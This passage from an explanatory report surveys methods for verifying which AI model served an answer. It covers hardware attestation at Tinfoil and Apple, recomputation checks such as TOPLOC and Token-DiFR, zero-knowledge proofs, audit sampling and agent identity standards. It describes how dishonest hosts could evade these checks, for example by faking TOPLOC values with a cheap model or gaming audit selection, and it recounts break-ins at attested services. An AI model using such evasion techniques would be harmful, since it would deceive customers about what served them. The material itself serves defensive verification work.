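1. **Measure.** As the virtual machine starts, the processor hashes each component it loads, beginning with the firmware and the core of the operating system. It combines the hashes into a single value, the measurement.
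2. **Create a connection key.** The measured software generates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves the protected memory.
3. **Sign.** The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the public connection key. It signs with a private key of its own, for which the chip's maker has issued a certificate.
4. **Check the signature.** The user's software verifies the signature and traces the certificate back to the maker's root certificate, which it already has.
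5. **Compare.** It compares the measurement with the value that the provider published for a particular release of its software.
6. **Connect.** It opens a TLS connection and confirms that the server uses the connection key in the report.

In simplified form, with components *c*₁ to *c*ₙ and a public connection key *K*, the chip computes:

```
m₀ = 0
mᵢ = H( mᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(cᵢ) )        for i = 1, 2, …, n
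s  = Sign( chip's private key, H( mₙ ‖ K ) )
```

Each value of *m* feeds into the next, so changing a component or the order in which components load changes the final measurement.

The last step prevents a dishonest host from showing the user a genuine report from one machine while sending her prompts to another. The connection has to end inside the measured machine, because no other machine has the private key. Replaying an old report fails for the same reason.

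### What the chip has to measure

A valid report shows that a certain machine started with certain software. To conclude that a particular model answered, the user needs the measurement, or checks that the measured software makes, to cover everything that could change the answer:

| Component | What a dishonest host could do if nobody checked it |
|---|---|
| Firmware and operating system | Alter any program that runs on top of them |
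| Serving program | Forward the prompt to another model |
| Weights | Load a smaller, compressed or retrained model |
| Settings | Cut the reasoning short or add a system prompt |
| GPUs | Use a GPU whose memory it can read or change |
| Router, if there is one | Choose a different model before the request arrives |

A measurement identifies the serving program but doesn't show what the program does. Someone has to read its source code to check that it runs the model it has loaded, so Cai and colleagues say the program has to be open source, even if the weights stay private.

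**Weights.** A basic attestation report doesn't cover the weights, because the serving program reads them from disk after the machine has started and the chip has taken its measurements. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts open-weight models in TEEs, solves this with a program called Modelwrap:

1. Modelwrap downloads a model at an exact commit, divides the files into blocks of 4 kilobytes and builds a tree of hashes over them, as a transparency log does over its entries. The result is a root hash of 32 bytes.
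2. The root hash goes into a configuration file. The hash of that file goes into the operating system's startup settings, which the processor measures.
3. Whenever the serving program reads a block of weights, a part of Linux called dm-verity checks the block against the root hash. If they don't match, the read fails.

The report therefore commits the machine to weights that it hasn't loaded yet. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks of 4,096 bytes, but the hash tree is only about 0.8% of the model's size, since each block needs a hash of 32 bytes.

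dm-verity checks each block as the program reads it, so a dishonest host cannot swap the files between a signature check and loading.

**Settings.** The measured configuration has to fix how much the model reasons, along with any system prompt and the chat template. A hash of the weights alone would not have exposed the relays that apparently ran the real Gemini-2.5-flash with its reasoning cut short. Some settings, such as temperature, arrive with each request, so anyone reading the source code should also check that the serving program applies them unchanged.

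The main processor can't measure a GPU directly, so on Tinfoil's machines the startup software requests a signed report from each NVIDIA GPU, checks that the GPU is in confidential mode, and stops if the check fails. The processor has measured this startup software, so a user who verifies the processor's report can also rely on the GPU check.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the servers use Apple's own chips and a reduced version of its device operating systems. A request goes through these steps:

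1. The device prepares the prompt, the name of the desired model and the settings.
2. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, offers the device a small group of them. It doesn't know who the user is, and a relay run by another company hides the device's internet address.
3. The device checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurement with a public log of Apple's releases.
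4. The device encrypts the request so that only the servers that passed can decrypt it.
5. One of them answers and deletes the user's data.

A server can run only programs that Apple has signed, and it can't load others later. Apple also left out remote login and general-purpose logging, so its own staff have no ordinary way to read a prompt or change the software on a running server. The model's files have the same protection against alteration as the code.

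In June 2026 Apple began extending PCC to Google's data centres, for models Apple built with technology from Google's Gemini. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a combination of Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple keeps an append-only record of every Google machine in the system, so an unknown server can't join unnoticed. Apple devices still accept only software that Apple has approved.

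InfoQ (2026) describes this as a preview that runs alongside Apple's own servers, with its capacity and locations undisclosed. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer, so the earliest users had weaker ones.

### Tinfoil's service on NVIDIA hardware

Tinfoil sells API access to open-weight models that run on NVIDIA GPUs with AMD or Intel processors. Tinfoil's *Backend infrastructure* explains how its client SDK performs the checks before sending a prompt.

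The SDK first connects to a router, which runs in its own TEE. The SDK verifies the router's report against the chip maker's root certificate, then compares the measurement with the one that Tinfoil's build process signed and recorded in Sigstore's public log. The router then makes the same checks on the machine that runs the model and forwards the request to it. Each response identifies the machine that served it.

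Tinfoil's router contains a fixed list that links each model's name to a source repository. To change the list, Tinfoil has to release a new version of the router, which has a new measurement. The company's ordinary servers only send the router a list of available machines.

Tinfoil itself could still substitute a different model. The router accepts the latest release in each model's linked repository, so if Tinfoil published a release with the wrong weights, the measurement would match and every automatic check would pass. The log would permanently record the release, but somebody would have to notice the substitution.

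The developer can rule this out for an open-weight model:

1. Find the model's commit and root hash in Tinfoil's configuration file, and confirm that the commit belongs to the publisher's own repository.
2. Run Modelwrap on that commit and compare the root hash with Tinfoil's.
3. Verify the running machine with `tinfoil attestation verify -e HOST -r REPOSITORY`. Tinfoil restricts connections to the machines that run the models, so she may have to verify the router and then read its list of approved machines.

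Tinfoil took about four minutes to build the root hash for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B (183 gigabytes) and 13 minutes for Moonshot's Kimi K2 (554 gigabytes), not counting the download. Few customers will do this, but the result is the same for everyone, so one independent person can help all the others by publishing it.

A coding agent that connects to such a service over ordinary TLS checks only the server's certificate, not the attestation. To check the attestation, the developer would need to send the agent's requests through a small program on her own machine that uses the SDK.

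### What outsiders can inspect

| | Apple's own PCC servers | Tinfoil |
|---|---|---|
| Who certifies the hardware | Apple | AMD or Intel, and NVIDIA |
| What checks the report | The user's Apple device | Tinfoil's SDK or command-line tool |
| Published software | Every production image, and the source code of some security-critical parts | Source code of all security-critical parts |
| Unpublished software | The rest of the source code | Billing and account management, which receive no prompts or answers |
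| Test environment | A simulated server that researchers can run on a Mac | A system image that anyone can rebuild bit for bit |
| Weights | Protected against alteration, but not on Apple's list of published items | Anyone can recompute the root hash of a public model |

Devices trust a release only after Apple has logged its measurement, but Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software. Until then, outsiders can see the measurement but can't inspect the software it identifies. They can catch a bad release later, after users have already sent it prompts.

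Tinfoil's design gives better evidence of which model answered, because an outsider can connect the attestation report to a public set of weights. Apple's design is probably stronger on privacy. It hides who sent each request, and Apple pays researchers who find flaws.

### Which frontier models are available

In late 2026, most large models available with attested access through an API are open-weight. NEAR AI, Phala, Tinfoil and Venice sell this kind of access.

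OpenAI is testing a similar system, Private Inference, for its own models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November 2026 that a small group of customers was testing an early version, which had no published price (凤凰网, *OpenAI测试私密推理功能*, 2026). The system processes prompts in attested environments, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI presents it as protection for customers' data.

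Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added a similar protection to its Model Vault service in September. It plans to publish the full serving software so auditors can check that it doesn't leak data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*).

Other companies use TEEs behind features of their own products. The Next Web reports that the new Siri uses a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on NVIDIA B200 GPUs in Google's cloud. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages, and Google has its own system, Private AI Compute. None of these helps someone choosing a model for a coding agent.

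The developer in the example can't yet check Claude this way. Anthropic has published design principles for running models in TEEs, but its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) acknowledges that users today cannot check that a response came from the model named. This is true of Claude, but too pessimistic for open-weight models on a service like Tinfoil's. Anthropic's new data protection scheme for businesses doesn't change this, because it stores a customer's data in the customer's own cloud account but doesn't identify the model.

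### How much it slows the model down

Cai and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on a single NVIDIA H100 with and without a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE reduced throughput from 971 to 943 tokens per second with 64 simultaneous requests, and from 117 to 99 with one request at a time. It also added 6 to 11 milliseconds to the delay before the first token, which a user would not notice.

In 2026, Asad and Grunseid tested larger models on a server with eight of NVIDIA's newer B200 GPUs. They ran each test twice on the same machine, once with the protection on and once with it off. Their main model was MiniMax-M2.7, which has 229 billion parameters.

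| Model | Hardware | Load | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | One H100 | One request | 15.38% |
| Llama-3-8B | One H100 | 64 requests | 2.88% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Four B200s | Mostly generating text | About 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Eight B200s | Mostly generating text | About 3% |

Between these two studies, *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports losses of 4–8% on H100s, which shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. The figures agree fairly well, given the different models and software. A commercial host handles many requests at once, so the 15% loss for a single request is less relevant to its costs.

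A poor configuration can reduce performance much more. Asad and Grunseid saw losses of 30–40% with standard serving software. Each instruction from the main processor to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer because the two communicate over an encrypted channel, and producing one token can require many instructions. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, the protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When they bundled the instructions to send them together, the step took only 4% longer.

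Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential hosting, so they benefit from a low number. They also left out startup and attestation time. Tinfoil found that checking the weights made loading them from a fast disk take about 80% longer, but a server normally loads them only once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that a larger model can reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection is on, so a host may need some spare capacity. Overall, speed no longer seems a good reason for a competent host to refuse attestation.

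### Trust in the chip maker

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that attestation requires the user to trust the hardware manufacturer's integrity instead of the provider's honesty. If Intel's certification key leaked, or if its chips had a serious flaw, a false report could look genuine.

For most services this is still an improvement, because a relay saves money each time it substitutes a cheaper model, while a chip maker gains nothing from the substitution and would lose a lot if customers stopped trusting its certificates.

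The argument is weaker for PCC on Apple's own servers, because Apple makes the chips, writes the software and runs the service. Apple has a third-party observer monitor the checks on new servers, and its public log makes it hard to secretly give one user different software. In Google's data centres, Apple requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for any component that could leak user data if compromised, so a fault at one vendor should not be enough to expose user data.

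### Closed weights

If the weights are secret, the user can't compute the expected hash. Cai and colleagues reply that the model's name can serve as a label for one hash. If the attestation report contains the same hash every time, the user knows that the provider hasn't changed the weights.

An unchanged hash proves that the provider is still running the same model, but not that it is the right model. A provider that loaded the wrong model on the first day would keep reporting the same wrong hash. The developer could still combine the hash with the statistical tests by carefully comparing the attested endpoint once with a source she trusts, and then checking that the hash hasn't changed instead of repeating the test every week. The measured software would also have to treat all requests alike, or the provider could still single out her test questions.

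When one company makes a model and another hosts it, the maker could publish a hash of each version's weights without releasing the weights themselves. A customer of a cloud company or relay could then check the host's report against the maker's list. She would have to trust the maker about its own model, but she already does that when she uses its official API. The maker would need to list a separate hash for each compressed form of a version it offers.

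### Flaws in running services

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes break-ins at two attested services that came to light in November 2026. At Phala, the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE, and the intruder had also broken into a monitoring system outside the TEE. Phala lacked a check that would refuse real customers' prompts while the bypass was on. OpenRouter had been sending Phala about 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, but sent none after 11 November.

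NEAR AI had its trusted execution environment (TEE) turned on, but between 6 and 8 November an attacker exploited flaws in the serving software to run malicious code inside it. The chip had correctly measured that software, including the flaws. Because the chip measures software as it loads, a later intrusion doesn't necessarily change the attestation report, and a customer who checked the report could have seen exactly the expected value.

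Public code lets outsiders look for such flaws before an attacker finds them, but reviewers have missed some. At NEAR AI, reviewers from teemoon, which makes an app for the service, came close. They noticed in August that part of the software required no password, but missed the other flaws needed for the attack. In a separate case, volunteers missed a weakness in Venice's encryption that could have exposed answers to an insider, despite four reviews since March, one of them by Miller.

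Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these three services, from 2025, and of no private inference provider that offers rewards for finding flaws in it. A valid report from a service that nobody has examined closely is therefore much weaker evidence than the mathematics implies. The developer should look for a recent independent audit of the exact release she is using.

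### Physical access

In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can defeat some of these protections. This matters more for model substitution than for many other threats, because the company being checked may own the server and could produce a false report with a valid signature.

Apple planned for such attackers in its original design. It takes high-resolution photographs of each server's components, seals the server, fits a switch that detects tampering, and inspects the server again at the data centre. Because each device encrypts its request for only a small group of servers, one compromised server could decrypt only a small portion of all requests. Apple's record of the machines in Google's data centres should also make it harder to pass off a server elsewhere as part of the system.

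Smaller services rarely have comparable controls, so the location of their servers matters. A company that rents machines in a large cloud provider's data centre usually can't touch them and would need the provider's help to carry out a physical attack, while an anonymous relay with hardware in its own office could do it alone. The developer should find out who has physical control of the servers, and give little weight to an attestation report if the seller won't tell her.

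## Proving an answer by recomputation or cryptography

An attestation report is only as reliable as the chip that signs it and the company that physically controls the server. Two other methods can tie an answer to particular weights without special hardware. In recomputation, a checker who holds the weights reruns a sample of requests. With a cryptographic proof, the server proves mathematically that it ran the stated computation, and anyone can check the proof without the weights.

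Suppose the developer's own server is too slow, and she pays a hosting company to run the same Granite model. She still has the verified weights, so she can try recomputing the company's answers.

### Why identical models give different numbers

Computers round the numbers inside a model after each step, so the order of the steps matters. The common 16-bit format bf16 keeps eight significant binary digits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, and it rounds 257 down to 256:

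```
(256 + 1) + 1  =  256 + 1  =  256
256 + (1 + 1)  =  256 + 2  =  258
```

A model adds up thousands of products to get each intermediate value, and a GPU splits these sums into parts. The split depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs that share the model, the software, and how many other requests the server is handling. The resulting differences are usually tiny, but if two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a large Qwen model received the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers.

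Software that always adds the numbers in the same order can remove this variation on identical machines. The developer rarely has the same GPUs and software as her hosting company, so her check has to tolerate small differences.

She gives her copy the prompt together with the company's answer and looks at what the model computes at each position. If she generated a new answer, one early difference would make the rest impossible to compare. The model can process all the tokens it is given at once instead of one by one, so checking is up to 100 times faster than generation, according to *INTELLECT-2* (2025).

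### TOPLOC

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare the values in a model's last hidden layer:

1. **Record.** Once every 32 new tokens, the server saves the 128 largest values and their positions. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes. Saving the whole layer for all 32 tokens would take about 262,000.
2. **Recompute.** The checker runs the prompt and answer through her own copy and finds the 128 largest values there.
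3. **Compare.** Each value has an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. The checker counts the exponents that differ. Where they agree, she measures how far apart the mantissas are.
4. **Decide.** For bf16, the answer fails if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the mantissas differ by more than 10 on average or have a median difference above 8.

The method uses the largest values because rounding affects them least. Ong and colleagues tested it on several models, GPUs and programs:

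| What differed between server and checker | Differing exponents out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Only the hardware or software | 28 at most |
| The server added a hidden instruction to the prompt | 67 at least |
| The server ran a different model | 125 at least |

They report no false alarms and no missed substitutions. They chose the thresholds partly from the same honest runs, so it isn't surprising that those runs passed. The wide gap between 28 and 67 is better evidence that the method works.

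Recording with TOPLOC takes the server 0.26 milliseconds per token, and a check takes 81 milliseconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. The company Prime Intellect used TOPLOC when it trained INTELLECT-2 with answers generated on outsiders' computers. It checked a random sample of the answers, paid for valid ones and penalised invalid ones.

TOPLOC has trouble distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit computation. More seriously, it doesn't check how the server chose each token. A dishonest company could write the answer with a cheap model, then run the real model over the finished text once to get the values TOPLOC checks. This pass costs much less than generating the answer with the real model, so the company would still save money.

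### Token-DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues address this weakness by checking the choice of tokens. A model gives every possible next token a score. In the sampling method they study, the server adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that always produces the same random sequence. A checker who knows the seed can repeat the choice.

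The server therefore records nothing extra. The checker needs the prompt, answer, seed, settings and weights. At temperature *T*, she calculates for each token:

```
total_i = score_i + T × noise_i
d       = highest total − total of the token the server returned
```

If the server returned "grey", with a total of 5.29 on her machine against 5.31 for "blue", then *d* is 0.02, which rounding could explain. If the server returned "green", with a total of 2.10, then *d* is 3.21, which rounding is unlikely to explain. She caps extreme values and averages *d* over many tokens. To set the threshold, she runs the genuine model on different acceptable machines and sees how high the average goes. Karvonen and colleagues evaluated their method at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

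Over 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides were honest. The table gives results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models they tested. Each number is the probability that a batch from an altered server scores higher than an honest batch, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| What the server changed | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed the weights to 4 bits | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
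| Compressed its stored results for earlier tokens to 8 bits | 0.922 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| Set the temperature to 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.556 | 0.624 | 0.769 |

They did not test replacement by a different model, which should be much easier to detect than compression.

The checker has to decide which differences are acceptable. One widely used program ran the unaltered Qwen model so differently from another program that its scores resembled those of the 8-bit compression in the table. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main honest baseline. Including it would make the test looser.

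At temperature zero there is no noise, so the developer can use the method today without the company's cooperation. In November 2025 Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B, using about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's results were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more, but Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template, which probably explains much of their difference.

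A dishonest company could run the genuine model only for requests sent at temperature zero. To check ordinary requests, the developer would need the company to accept her seed and disclose its sampling method.

### Committing to secret weights

Recomputation doesn't help a customer with a closed model, because she can't have the weights. The alternative starts with a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. A simple version is:

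```
C = H( weights ‖ secret random number )
```

The provider publishes *C* once. It can't later find different weights that give the same *C*, and the random number prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the weights.

Lim and Yong (2026) point out in *Seal, Then Sample* that a commitment identifies particular weights but not a product name. The customer therefore needs to get the commitment from the model's maker.

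### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is:

```
The server knows weights W such that
    commitment(W) = C    and    model(W, prompt, seed) = answer
```

Checking a computation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a server claims this product, in which the last number should be 50:

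```
W = | 1  2 |    X = | 5  6 |    claimed product Y = | 19  22 |
    | 3  4 |        | 7  8 |                        | 43  51 |
```

The checker picks two random numbers, *r* = (2, 3). She multiplies X by *r* to get (28, 38), then multiplies W by that result to get (104, 236). Multiplying the claimed Y by *r* gives (104, 239), so the claim is false. She would have missed the error only if the random number multiplying it had been zero, which is very unlikely when she picks from billions of numbers. For large matrices, this check takes far less computation than multiplying W by X.

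In this example she still has to see W. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by using the commitment in place of W. It links similar random checks through every layer of the model and masks the remaining numbers so that they reveal nothing. A hash function supplies the random choices, so the server can make the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

Cryptographic proofs work with whole numbers and exact rules, so the server has to run an integer version of the model in which every rounding step is fixed. This removes the variation between machines, but the integer model can give different answers from the original.

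### Proving times from 2022 to 2026

*Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) presented the first such proof for an image-recognition model of realistic size. zkLLM, the first well-known system for large language models, followed in 2024 and took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. Checking a proof is much faster. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-parameter model with zkLLM and 2.36 seconds to check the proof. Ong and colleagues list the 803 seconds as checking time, but it is proving time.

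Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic published FlashProve, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system for open-weight models and compares the two:

| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters |
| What one proof covers | A whole reply, including random sampling and where it stops | By default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens |
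| Proving speed on one GPU | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | About 111 tokens a second, in batches of 24 texts |
| Size of a proof | 135 MiB | 18.8 MB |
| Hides the weights | No | Yes |

Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token, so FlashProve's task is smaller than the model's total parameter count suggests. Solberg finds that FlashProve takes about as long as Sable per token and active parameter, but FlashProve also hides the weights. FlashProve can optionally check every token of a stored reply against a looser standard. It can't detect a reply that the server cut short, because the remaining text passes as a shorter reply.

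Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that FlashProve takes 70 to 95 times as long as ordinary use of the model. Solberg gives a factor of 41 to 50 for Sable when compared with his own program for running the integer model, but the factor is about 90 when compared with faster standard software. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives a range of about 0.02 to 0.9 seconds of proving per token for published systems, so both systems are near or beyond the fast end of that range.

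Proving 4,096 tokens with Sable costs 6.4 cents in rented computing, and proving 16,384 tokens, which is closer to the length of a coding agent's request, costs 28 cents. Proving 200 of these longer requests would cost $56, and these figures are for a model much smaller than today's best.

The integer models also lose some accuracy. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B assigns the highest probability to the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. For two newer Qwen models, the integer version scored at most 1.7 percentage points lower than the original on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. A valid proof shows only what the integer model answered, so a provider should publish how closely that model matches the original.

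Each Sable proof leaks a little information about the weights, enough to reveal them after about 20,000 proofs. The leak doesn't matter for an open model but rules Sable out for a closed one. FlashProve is a prototype that Anthropic demonstrated on Meta's open model, so it doesn't yet give the developer a proof for Claude.

### How many answers to check

A company that has to prove or record every answer may find the cost too high, but random checks can still expose regular cheating. If a share *f* of the answers is false and the developer checks *n* of them at random, then:

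```
chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ
```

With 2% false answers and 150 checks, this is 1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 95%. The number of checks depends on the share of false answers and hardly at all on the total, so 150 checks work about as well for a million answers as for ten thousand:

| Share of false answers | Checks for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
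| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

150 TOPLOC checks take about 12 seconds of computing. Proving 150 answers of 4,096 tokens with Sable would take almost four hours and cost $9.60. Proving all 10,000 answers would cost $640.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The server can't predict the checks.** It also has to fix its answers and records before anyone selects the sample. Lim and Yong prove random pieces of a computation and show what happens if the server's own records determine the selection. A cheat can alter the records and try again until the selection misses the false piece, at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on a small model. The random choice should come from someone else.
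- **The server can't avoid a check by refusing.** The developer has to count missing evidence as a failure.
- **Every check catches a false answer.** If a check catches only 80% of them, the chance falls from 95% to 91%. Token-DiFR often needs several answers to detect a subtle change, so the formula doesn't fit it well in such cases.
- **Honest answers always pass.** If each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, 150 checks of an honest company have a 78% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so a single failure proves little.
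- **The sample represents the answers she cares about.** An auditor who samples all customers' requests could easily miss a company that cheats only one customer.

If all 150 answers pass, the developer can be 95% confident that no more than about 2% of the answers are false. She still doesn't know whether any particular unchecked answer is genuine.

The same formula shows the limits of checking only part of a computation. Lim and Yong divided a run of Llama-2-70B into 163 pieces and proved five of them in 1,259 seconds. They always included the first and last pieces and chose the other three at random. If one of the remaining 161 pieces was false, they had only a 1.9% chance of selecting it. It would take 160 separate audits of the same fault to have a 95% chance of selecting it at least once.

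*IMMACULATE* (2026) applies random checks to closed models. The provider publishes a commitment to its model and logs about a kilobyte per token. An auditor sends requests like an ordinary customer, then reveals who they are and demands a proof for the answers. The provider can't treat these requests differently unless it recognises the auditor in advance.

### Comparison with trusted hardware

| | Recomputation | Cryptographic proof | Trusted hardware |
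|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the user must trust | Whoever reruns the requests, possibly herself | The proof software and the source of the commitment | The chip maker, whoever controls the server, and the reviewers of its software |
| Who needs the weights | The server and the checker | Only the server | Only the server |
| Cost to the server | Nothing with Token-DiFR, 0.26 ms per token with TOPLOC | Tens of times the cost of the answer | Usually a few percent of its speed |
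| Cost to the checker | One fast run of the model per checked answer | 19 seconds on one processor core for a 4,096-token proof with Sable | Almost nothing |

Recomputation is the best choice for an open model. The developer can rerun a few of the hosting company's Granite answers herself. If the model is too large for her machine, she can pay someone else to do it, but then she has to trust them and show them her prompts.

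For a closed model, trusted hardware is the more practical option today wherever a provider offers it. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker. A relay could pass on such a proof, but the check would fail if the relay changed the prompt or answer, because the proof covers the exact text of both. A developer that lets cloud companies host its closed model can already check them by recomputation, because it has the weights, but customers have to take the developer's word for the result.

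## Signed identities for whole agents

So far the developer has checked an agent she runs herself. When another company's agent contacts hers, she can't open its files or read its settings, so she has to rely on what its operator sends her. Several proposals would have operators send a signed statement of the agent's identity. How much that helps depends on what the statement covers and whether the signer can know if it's true.

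### Agent cards

Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in 2025 so that agents from different companies could exchange messages and tasks. Each agent has a card, a short file at a standard address on its operator's website. According to specification.website, the card must include a name, description, version, network addresses, capabilities, input and output formats, and skills (here, tasks the agent offers rather than instructions for a model). The operator can add its own name, login methods and a signature. None of the listed fields is for the model, harness or system prompt.

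Two programs can write the same card with different spacing or field order, which would give different hashes. The signer therefore puts the card into a standard form before signing it. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the recipient's software does the same, then checks the signature with a key fetched from an address given alongside the signature. A forger could give their own address, so the recipient also has to check that the address belongs to the company named on the card.

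Signing is optional in version 1.0 of the protocol, but clients should verify a signature if there is one. The protocol's software kits include functions for signing and verifying. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that each operator still has to decide whose signatures to accept and what to do when a signer withdraws a key.

In an example from the documentation for AG2, a free toolkit for building agents, one line of code sets a weather agent's model to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another gives the server a key for signing the card. The operator could change the model without changing anything on the card. AG2 can also rewrite the card for each request and sign it again, so the running server needs access to the key. An intruder who took over the server could probably sign a false card.

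### Signed web requests

Agents also visit ordinary websites, whose owners want to recognise automated visitors. The name that a visiting program sends is only text, so any program can send a false one. The Web Bot Auth working group at the IETF, the body that writes most internet standards, is developing signatures to fix this. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the method:

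1. The operator publishes a public key at a web address.
2. Its agent adds that address to each request, along with a creation time, an expiry time and a signature. The signature covers these items and the domain of the site that the agent is visiting.
3. The site fetches the key from the address and verifies the signature.

A valid signature shows that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. The site can then recognise a returning visitor and, if the address is the standard one on a company's domain, link the visitor to that domain. Meunier and Major say that the signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. Their definition of an agent includes an ordinary browser, so the signature isn't evidence that an AI model is involved.

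The minimum signature doesn't cover the page requested or any data sent to it. Anyone who sees a signed request, such as the operator of a server along the way, can reuse the signature on the same site with different contents until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. An agent that places orders should also sign the page's address and a hash of the order, which the draft allows but doesn't require.

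The working group's version, dated 1 September 2026, is still a draft but is meant to become a standard. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), would let operators publish an agent's purpose and expected rate of requests, but these would be the operator's own claims. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that a site needs more than a visitor's identity to decide whether to let it in.

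### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) would add an outside party that checks identities and records changes. It gives each agent a name made of a version number and a domain, such as `ans://v2.3.0.orders.supplier.example`. In *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026) describe registration:

1. The operator proves to a registration authority that it controls the domain, much as publishers do for the official MCP Registry.
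2. The operator receives two certificates. One is an ordinary website certificate for the domain, and the other ties a key to the full name, including the version.
3. The authority records the registration in a transparency log.

Any change to the agent's software or capabilities requires a new version number and a new registration. Courtney and colleagues want to prevent a supplier from passing a security audit and then quietly updating its model. If the supplier follows the rule, its customers will see the new version number.

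But the authority checks only who controls the domain, and the minimum registration contains no hash of the code or the model. A supplier that ignores the rule keeps a valid certificate for the old version. A monitoring service compares the agent's public records with the log but doesn't inspect the software behind them. Courtney and colleagues therefore claim only that the system proves "which version was declared and when".

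ANS is further from being a standard than Web Bot Auth. The draft by Courtney and colleagues is an individual submission with no formal standing at the IETF, and its April version was due to expire on 15 October. In June the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it intended to launch ANS as an open standard.

### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST, the US standards agency, has concentrated on agents that a company runs on its own systems. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents. They asked what information an agent's identity should contain, whether it should be permanent or last for one task, and whether to tie it to particular hardware, software or organisations. They did not ask about checking which model an agent uses,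 and they left agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received over 600 formal responses. NIST's *Back to the Future*, published in August, draws on them to describe common bad habits. People share their own passwords with agents, or give them keys that work for years and give access to far more than the task needs. They run agents under their own accounts, as the developer does with Claude Code, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the person or the agent did something. When agents frequently ask for approval, people learn to click "allow" without reading. NIST recommends that each agent have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

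Some respondents wanted more than a credential. Pindrop, which sells fraud detection for calls and online meetings, asked for systems that also assess an agent's behaviour and can trace each action to a person's authorisation. Two industry coalitions, whose comments Kotz summarises, asked for lasting logs that separate what a person intended from what the agent did. A reader of NIST's August post pointed out that an agent can switch tools or pass the work to another agent after getting permission, so the work can stop matching what the user authorised even while every identity and permission is valid.

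NIST also collected comments through a separate request about agent security. The Technology Policy Institute (2026) found that Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and others wanted agents to have unique credentials, narrow permissions and very fast revocation. Respondents generally saw NIST's existing digital identity guidelines as an incomplete foundation for agents. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents viewed security practices in general the same way.

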